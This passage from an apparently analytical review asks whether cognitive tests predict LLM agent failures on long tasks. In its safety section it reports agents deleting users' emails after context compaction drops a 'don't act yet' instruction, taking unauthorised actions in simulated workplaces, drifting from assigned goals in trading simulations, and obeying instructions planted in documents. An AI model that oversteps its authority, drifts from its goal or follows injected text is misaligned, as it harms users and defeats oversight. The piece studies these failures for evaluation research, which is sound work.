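Khanal and colleagues also claim that success declines faster than compounding predicts. They treat a long task as equivalent to about four short ones. For Qwen3 30B, this predicts a success rate of 0.758⁴, or 33%, compared with an actual rate of 22.2%. But by the same calculation, eight of the ten models succeed more often than predicted. Mistral 24B, for example, has a predicted rate of 29% and an actual rate of 62.6%. Results for medium tasks, counted as two short ones, are mixed. The equivalence between long and short tasks is also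 only an assumption, so these data don't show whether the models' horizon residuals are positive or negative.

The second setup gave each model a notepad, with all its notes added to the prompt on every turn. Khanal and colleagues report that the notepad reduced partial-credit scores on the longer tasks for six models and made no real difference for the other four. Kimi K2.5's score fell the most, from 0.85 to 0.71. Writing notes uses up steps, and the runs limited both steps and text, so higher limits might have changed the result. Automatic summaries had also helped little on average in NeuroCognition's search test, although some weaker models gained a lot. Adding a memory may therefore not fix an agent's failures, even if they look like forgetting.

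Khanal and colleagues also tried to detect when an agent's behavior breaks down. They labeled a run a "meltdown" when the variety of the agent's last five tool calls rose above a threshold. Meltdowns were most common in two of the best models. One of these, DeepSeek V3, had them in 19% of its runs on very long tasks. Khanal and colleagues suggest that strong models try more ambitious strategies, which sometimes go wrong.

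A simpler explanation is that the measure detects the wrong thing. At the chosen threshold, five calls count as a meltdown only if they use at least four different tools, which could just as well be normal work. The measure would miss an agent that calls the same tool over and over. Psychologists call this pattern perseveration in the card-sorting test, and detecting it would require counting how often an agent repeats actions that have already failed.

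### Classifying agent failures

A cognitive score might predict a particular kind of failure better than it predicts overall success. Testing this requires a reliable way to classify failures. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, introduce HORIZON, which sorts failures into seven categories:

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Environment | A command fails for lack of permission, and the agent continues as if it had worked |
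| Instruction | The agent should leave some files alone but changes all of them |
| Planning error | The agent deletes a backup before it has finished moving the data |
| History error accumulation | An early table omits a filter, and later analyses reuse the table |
| False assumption | The agent assumes that every database table has a certain column |
| Catastrophic forgetting | The agent ignores a "new items only" condition that is still in its context |
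| Memory limitation | Earlier figures have dropped out of the context window |

Wang and colleagues collected more than 3,100 runs of agents based on versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4, on tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They lengthened the tasks in a controlled way, either by inserting steps that the agent could not skip or by combining several tasks into one. Agents usually kept succeeding when tasks were slightly longer, but their success rate dropped sharply as tasks grew further. This drop came especially early on web tasks.

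A sharp drop in success suggests more than steady compounding of errors, but it isn't conclusive, because one level of extension could add several actions. The combined tasks would allow a fairly easy direct check: multiply the success rates on the separate tasks to predict success on the combined one, then compare that prediction with the actual rate to get the horizon residual.

A language model classified the failures. On 40 runs, its labels agreed closely with one human expert's (κ = 0.84, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Two human experts agreed less with each other (κ = 0.61), so the model may have matched one person's judgment rather than a standard that experts share. Also, 40 runs is a small sample for checking seven categories.

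Wang and colleagues conclude that planning and memory failures become dominant as tasks get longer. But the first four categories in the table account for 72.5% of failures overall. The last three account for only 27.5%, and because they include false assumptions, memory failures in the strict sense make up an even smaller share. Memory failures may still become more common on the longest tasks, but planning and execution account for more failures overall.

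The last two categories also show a limit on what most cognitive tests can predict. In n-back, WMIP and PI-LLM, all the relevant information stays in the prompt. These tests might predict how often an agent ignores a condition that is still in its context, but not what happens after the software removes that condition.

### Cognitive tests of agent memory

Many agents use a separate memory system that stores facts from earlier sessions and retrieves them later. *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (Ding and Wu, September 2026) tests such systems directly. In its test, MemProbe, a memory system goes through a series of short sessions that establish a fact and then challenge it. At the end, the system must report the fact's current and earlier values, where the information came from and the order of events.

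The 56 series fall into four groups, each based on a paradigm from human memory research:

| Paradigm | What happens after the fact is stored |
|---|---|
| Interference | A valid update and a similar but irrelevant fact compete with it |
| Misinformation | A source, which may or may not be reliable, contradicts it |
| Consolidation strength | A challenge follows after either much or little earlier confirmation |
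| Reconsolidation | The system recalls the old fact just before new information arrives |

A good memory system should accept valid updates, which Ding and Wu call plasticity, and resist unreliable ones, which they call stability. They tested six systems, using the same language model to read the stored information and answer the questions. The best system, A-MEM, answered 88.4% of questions correctly, and the weakest, Mem0, answered 41.5%.

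Two systems in the middle had similar overall scores but made different errors:

| Accuracy | Graphiti | LangMem |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 62.5% | 65.2% |
| Series with a valid update | 58.9% | 63.4% |
| Series where the old value should stay | 66.1% | 67.0% |
| Questions about the current value | 66.1% | 80.4% |
| Questions about the previous value | 96.4% | 67.9% |

Graphiti kept a better record of earlier values, while LangMem did better on current ones. The 28.5-point gap on previous values is statistically reliable, although its 95% interval is wide, from 9 to 48 points. The plasticity and stability scores, in the second and third rows, barely distinguish the two systems, so the useful difference appears only when the questions separate old values from new ones.

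Ding and Wu also checked whether errors about the source of information occurred because the memory system had not retrieved the source or because the reading model had failed to use it. Failures by the reading model caused six to nine errors with each memory system, while missing information caused from one error with Cognee to 20 with Mem0. A better reading model could avoid the first kind of error but could not recover the missing information.

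These results concern questions about stored facts. They could help a developer choose a memory system for an agent that has to keep old addresses or report the latest ones. They don't show whether an agent with a better MemProbe profile completes more long tasks, which will depend on how often those tasks require old or changing information.

### A study that could settle the question

Studies so far have related a tracking score to leaderboard results and, separately, classified agents' failures. A direct test would give the same models a cognitive battery and a set of long tasks, then use the battery scores to predict long-task failures in models that weren't used to fit the predictor.

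Before running the agents, the researchers would state which failure each condition contrast should predict:

| Condition contrast | Expected failure on a long task |
|---|---|
| Recalling the latest value after many updates instead of few | Using an old file name or setting after it has changed |
| Reporting a score that changes instead of one that stays the same | Acting on a wrong belief about which files exist |
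| Choosing a card after a rule change instead of before it | Repeating an action that has already failed |
| Solving a problem with an irrelevant number instead of without it | Using an irrelevant figure from a tool's output |

Models should have the same reasoning settings in the cognitive tests as in the agent tasks. If the tests forbid written steps but the agent tasks allow them, the tests measure the model under a condition it never encounters as an agent.

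The researchers would also run each agent on short stages of the tasks and calculate its horizon residual. They could then fit this equation to most of the model families:

horizon residual = a + b × general capability score + c × cognitive score + error

Researchers would then check whether the cognitive score improves predictions for model families not used in the fitting. The residual is hard to predict because it already accounts for success on the short stages. If a general score and short-stage success predict long-task performance just as well without the battery, a developer has little reason to run it for this purpose.

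The cost need not be prohibitive, even with the 85 or so models needed to detect a modest partial correlation. For tasks like the four-repair example, each model would need about 250 attempts at the full task and at each stage to bring the standard error of its residual down to 0.2. The roughly 106,000 runs would cost around $500 at the average price per run that Khanal and colleagues paid for open-weight models. The strongest closed models and longer tasks would cost far more, and finding 85 sufficiently different models might be harder than paying for the runs.

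A smaller study could test predictions within one model. Suppose a battery shows that a model becomes unreliable once a value has changed more than 20 times. The researchers would predict that the model, working as an agent, fails more often at stages where a setting has changed that many times. They would then remove the outdated values from the history in a random half of the runs, keeping the files and the length of the history the same. If this reduced failures mainly at the predicted stages, the test would have identified both where the agent fails and how to prevent those failures.

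## Predicting safety-relevant behavior

An agent can finish its task and still do harm along the way, for instance by deleting files its user wanted to keep. The table lists five behaviors that worry safety researchers, each with a cognitive test that might predict it:

| Behavior | Test that might predict it | Possible link |
|---|---|---|
| Losing a rule the user gave earlier | Recalling the latest value among many outdated ones | Both require finding one item in a long, crowded history |
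| Drifting from an assigned goal | Card sorting after a rule change | Both require breaking with a pattern of earlier choices |
| Obeying instructions found in documents | Ignoring instruction-like distractors | Both require treating text as material to work on |
| Exceeding authorized scope | Go/no-go | Both require withholding an available response |
| Acting confidently when wrong | Confidence ratings | An agent that can't recognize its weak answers has no reason to stop and ask |

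These links are hypotheses. No published study seems to have used scores from a cognitive battery to predict any of the five behaviors. Researchers have mostly studied the behaviors directly, though a few have tried to predict how a model will behave from short tests or questionnaires.

The simplest case is predicting how a model handles instructions in documents, because Su and colleagues' DistractionIF measures almost the same behavior. On that test, larger Qwen3 models did worse without reasoning.

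### Rules that disappear from an agent's history

Long jobs produce more text than a context window can hold, so the software around an agent periodically replaces older text with a short summary. Developers call this compaction. The summary usually keeps the goal and the progress so far, but it may leave out a rule about how to do the work.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an email agent, after a reported incident in which an agent had deleted emails. The user asked which emails to delete and added, "don't act until I tell you to." In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before its context was compacted into a summary. Afterward, when the user sent a message such as "continue", it deleted emails in 30 sessions. In 28 of those 30, the summary had left out the user's instruction to wait.

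In a larger test, the compaction methods kept only 17% of such rules on average, though the result depended heavily on the method and setting. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, kept between 6.7% and 98%. Wang and colleagues also looked at 126 rules that people had written in real bug reports, and no method kept more than 28.6% of them.

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, found a similar effect in seven models. None broke a rule while it was visible, but after compaction they broke it 30% of the time on average. Chen then had one model write the summary and another act on it. The table shows how often the acting model broke rules specific to an organization, such as a ban on emailing outsiders:

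| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek acting | GLM acting | Claude acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM looked very reliable with its own summaries but broke the rules in about half of its runs with DeepSeek's. A memory test of the acting model would therefore miss much of the risk. DeepSeek's summaries led to violations in 93% of its own runs but only 33% of Claude's, so Chen goes a little too far in concluding that violations depend on the model that writes the summary, not on the one that acts. Each percentage comes from just 15 runs.

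The effect of compaction also depended on where the rules appeared. Compaction had no effect on rules in the system message, which holds the developer's standing instructions, because the software preserved that message. When the same rules came from the user, violations rose by 50 percentage points. Adding the rules back after every compaction took about 47 tokens and reduced violations to zero. A developer can do this without knowing anything about the model's working memory.

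### Forgetting a limit or overriding it

An agent may exceed its authority because it has lost an instruction, or because it pursues the task despite the instruction. A memory test is relevant only to lost instructions. The overall risk has two parts:

P(violation) = P(rule lost) × P(violation if lost) + P(rule kept) × P(violation if kept)

In the email experiment, the summary lost the rule in 75 sessions and kept it in 25. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 and in 2 of the 25, so:

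P(violation) = 0.75 × 0.37 + 0.25 × 0.08 = 0.30

If the summaries had lost the rule half as often, the rate would have fallen to about 19%, assuming the agent behaved the same way in each case. These estimates are rough, partly because the 100 sessions came from only 20 random seeds, each with five different follow-up messages.

When the user repeated the rule right after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. Losing the rule during compaction can't explain these deletions, because the rule was in the latest message. The deletions don't show deliberate defiance either, because the agent may have had conflicting accounts of what the user wanted. At least one summary had turned the request for suggestions into a task of deleting promotional and spam emails.

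Violations after a rule has disappeared are weak evidence of an agent's motives. Most of the actions Chen prohibited were ordinary office work, such as sending a contract to an outside lawyer. When Chen stated no rule, models did what the rule would have forbidden 47% of the time. Compaction increased violations by 50 points for organization-specific rules, but by only 6 points for widely recognized safety norms, such as not destroying a production database. Models often refuse requests to violate those norms even without a rule.

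*The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined unauthorized actions more systematically, with five models in 16 simulated workplaces. The researchers varied the pressure to finish, whether the summary omitted the limits on the agent's authority, and whether the software made a forbidden action available. The agent always had an authorized way to finish the task. When the limits were missing and a forbidden action was available, agents took it in 55% of runs.

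Ying and colleagues also report no violations when no forbidden action was available, but their definition guarantees this result because it counts only unauthorized actions that have an external effect. The informative comparison keeps the action available and changes only whether the agent knows its limits. In ten further workplaces, agents violated the limits in 62% of runs when they didn't know them and in none of 250 runs when they did.

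This is strong evidence that missing information can cause agents to take unauthorized actions. It is much weaker evidence about agents that know a limit and can succeed only by breaking it, because the agents tested always had a permitted alternative.

After a real incident, an investigator could check whether the rule was still in the agent's context when it acted and, if not, rerun the agent from that point with the rule restored. If the agent still broke the rule, better memory would probably not have prevented the incident.

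### Rules that stay in the prompt

Models can also stop following a rule that is still in their context. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) had 12 models investigate a fictional server failure under eight formatting rules. Three rules required something, such as an incident number in every reply, and five prohibited something, such as bullet points. In the main condition, the prompt also contained descriptions of 20 unneeded tools, which added roughly 10,000 tokens.

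Mistral Large 3 obeyed the ban on bullet points in 73% of trials at turn 5 but in only 33% at turn 16. It included the incident number every time. Two of the other three models with detailed data showed the same pattern, while Gemma 4 31B followed nearly all the rules throughout. A developer who checked only for required items, such as the incident number, would have missed the decline.

Gamage attributes the decline to attention being spread over more text, but the conversation history may also contribute. Each earlier reply that contains the incident number gives the model another example to copy, while replies that obey a ban give it nothing to copy. Once the model has broken the rule by using bullet points, it may copy those too, much as errors followed earlier errors in the running-total task. Removing the formatting from earlier replies would test this explanation.

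The go/no-go task seems to be the closest laboratory counterpart to following prohibitions in a long conversation. But the nine largest models in CogBattery always withheld a response when they should have, so the task can't show which of them will start breaking prohibitions as a conversation goes on.

It is also unclear how far Gamage's results apply to safety rules. Models have no special training against bullet points, and Gamage acknowledges that nobody has tested whether a ban on revealing passwords would weaken at the same rate.

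### Drifting from an assigned goal

Goal drift is an agent's departure over time from the goal that its developer or user set. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured it in a stock-trading simulation. In one version, the agent's main goal was to minimize the carbon emissions of its portfolio, but it first had to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size. They compared its later purchases with those of an agent that had pursued low emissions from the start:

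drift through actions = share of budget spent on low-emission stocks in the baseline run − share in the test run

If the shares are 80% and 60%, the drift is 0.2. Drift in the other direction counts as zero. A separate score measures failure to sell the old high-profit stocks.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly drifted after 64 steps of pursuing profit, or more than 90,000 tokens, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. To test whether distance from the original instruction caused the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with an equally long message that repeated a single token. Most drift scores fell well below their original levels. When they instead replaced the agent's earlier replies with random strings, drift rose with the number of such replies. This suggests that agents were copying patterns in their history more than forgetting the goal, though most of the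 supporting correlations were not statistically significant.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the work with newer models. Under pressure from simulated news and emails, all of them except GPT-4o mini kept to the profit goal for 30 steps with almost no drift. But Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction when they took over a simulation in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Across the trading experiments, only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently.

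Menon and colleagues have also probably come closest so far to directly testing whether a short task predicts how an agent will behave. They gave each model one goal in the system message and the opposite goal in a user message, then recorded which one it followed. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system message in every run, and they also resisted drift well. Qwen3-235B came next on the short test but was prone to drift. The Gemini models usually obeyed the user on the short test, yet resisted drift better than Qwen.

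The short test therefore predicted drift poorly, although eight model versions are too few to estimate the relation precisely. One likely reason is that the test measures whom a model obeys when two people disagree, whereas drift in the takeover experiment involved continuing a mistaken course of action.

Some apparent drift came from misunderstanding the task, as did some n-back errors. GPT-5-mini often fell short of the goal after a takeover until the instructions stated that it had to use the whole budget, including stocks it already held.

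A low drift score does not always mean safe behavior, either. In a second environment, a simulated emergency room, the assigned goal was to put insured patients first. An agent "drifted" if it put the sickest patients first instead.

### Whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones

An agent that recognizes when it is probably wrong can stop and ask for help. Psychologists measure this ability with the type-2 AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). "Type 2" refers to judgments about one's own answers. The measure is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half:

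type-2 AUROC = P(confidence is higher when correct) + ½ × P(confidence is equal)

Suppose a model gives three correct answers with confidence of 90%, 80% and 60%, and two wrong ones with 80% and 50%. Pairing each correct answer with each wrong one gives six pairs. The correct answer has higher confidence in four pairs and equal confidence in one, which counts as half, so the AUROC is 4.5 / 6 = 0.75. An AUROC of 0.5 means that confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones no better than chance.

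Overconfidence is average confidence minus accuracy, and AUROC does not measure it. Lowering every confidence rating by 20 points would leave AUROC unchanged, because the ratings would stay in the same order.

On CogBattery's two-choice knowledge questions, Hou and colleagues found that models did worse than people on both measures:

| | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65.9% | 72.2% |
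| Average stated confidence | 85.9% | 79.3% |
| Overconfidence | 20.0 points | 7.1 points |
| Type-2 AUROC | 0.573 | 0.714 |

The AUROC was below the human average in 47 of the 54 models. But it rose by about 0.12 for every tenfold increase in model size, and among the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters, the average gap from humans was 0.026, with an interval that includes zero. A confidence score may therefore partly duplicate a general capability score.

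The probability a model assigns to its chosen answer often indicates its accuracy better than the confidence it states. Hou and colleagues reran 51 models to measure these token probabilities, which gave an AUROC of 0.705 across the 48 models where they could calculate it, close to the human figure for stated confidence. Within a typical model, token probabilities and stated confidence were only weakly related (median rank correlation 0.16). A developer with access to token probabilities might therefore catch more errors by using them than by asking the model how sure it is. Applying this to agents would be harder because a plan with many steps has no single answer token to check.

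In CogBattery, models also bet one or two sweets on their own answers. Of the 54 models, 37 always bet the same amount, and 29 of those always bet one sweet. Gemma 3 27B classified 86.7% of the items correctly but always bet one sweet. If the bets were taken as a measure of confidence, this accurate model would have had no confidence in its answers.

In a second run, Hou and colleagues labeled the wagers A and B, then swapped the labels. Thirty of 51 models chose the same letter at least 90% of the time, whichever amount it stood for. Only seven usually changed letters to keep the same amount. Most constant wagers therefore probably came from a preference for one label, so a developer can learn very little from them about whether a model will act rashly.

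### Whether models act on their confidence

Even a good confidence signal is useful only if it affects what a model does. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether it does, using 1,000 factual questions with four options each. Models first had to choose an answer, and later saw the same questions with a fifth option to abstain. A model's confidence in the first round predicted whether it abstained in the second far better than the question's difficulty did.

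GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its wrong answers fell from 36.3% of all questions to 13.4%, but its correct answers fell by more percentage points, from 63.7% to 30.0%. Accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%. The prompt had encouraged caution by warning that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them did.

To test for a causal effect, Kumaran and colleagues altered the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B. They took the difference between its average activity on confident and unconfident trials, then added or subtracted this difference as the model answered new questions. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions with the strongest push toward low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest push toward high confidence. This matters for safety because wrong answers rose as abstention fell, from about 14% of all questions to 43%, according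 to a rough calculation from the published accuracies.

The intervention clearly changed behavior, but it may have changed more than confidence. Kumaran and colleagues defined confident trials as trials where the model strongly preferred its best answer to abstaining, so the pattern may also include a direct tendency to answer. They attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in probability from abstaining to answering. But Gemma always chose its most probable option, so such a shift is almost the same as deciding to answer.

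In the last experiment, the instructions told models to abstain below a stated level of confidence. Models abstained more as the level rose, but not exactly as instructed. For GPT-4o, the level at which it abstained half the time was roughly:

threshold = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6

GPT-4o was instructed to answer whenever its confidence exceeded a given threshold, but when it was 80% confident, it abstained half the time at a threshold of only 46%. The wording of the instructions also affected abstention. Gemma rarely abstained under the original instructions, so the experimenters tried 20 rewordings and used the most effective one.

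Stated confidence also helped predict abstention in all four models analyzed, even after accounting for token probabilities. Kumaran and colleagues left out Llama 3.1 70B, which abstained only 4% of the time, so the evidence does not cover models that rarely abstain. They also tested only multiple-choice questions, so it is unknown whether an agent that abstains appropriately on those would pause before an irreversible action.

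### Questionnaires and conduct

Asking a model how it usually behaves would take less effort than observing it. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 questionnaire items about habits specific to language models, such as refusing harmless requests. Each of the 25 models completed the questionnaire 30 times, and 151 people rated samples of the models' actual responses.

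The questionnaire gave consistent results, but they barely matched the human ratings, with an average correlation of 0.09 (95% interval −0.07 to 0.18). Wordiness was a partial exception, at 0.40. On responsiveness, self-reports correlated at 0.53 with ratings by other language models but at only 0.18 with ratings by people. A developer who used a language model to check the questionnaire could therefore overestimate its validity.

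Fitted risk parameters are no safer to rely on as predictors of behavior, since they changed when prompts expressed probabilities in words, and nobody seems to have compared them with the risks agents take on real tasks.

Self-reports agreed with behavior in Arike and colleagues' trading simulation. At the end of each run, they asked the agent what goal it was pursuing, and the agents that had drifted most from their assigned goal were the most likely to name the wrong one. But each agent answered with its trading history in the prompt, so it could have inferred the goal from its own trades.

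A related problem is that a model may act consistently with its questionnaire answers only because they are still in the prompt. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) proposes checking for this by comparing self-reports with behavior, both within one conversation and across separate ones. A questionnaire could help a developer before deployment only if the agreement held across separate conversations, because the agent would normally start work without those answers in the prompt.
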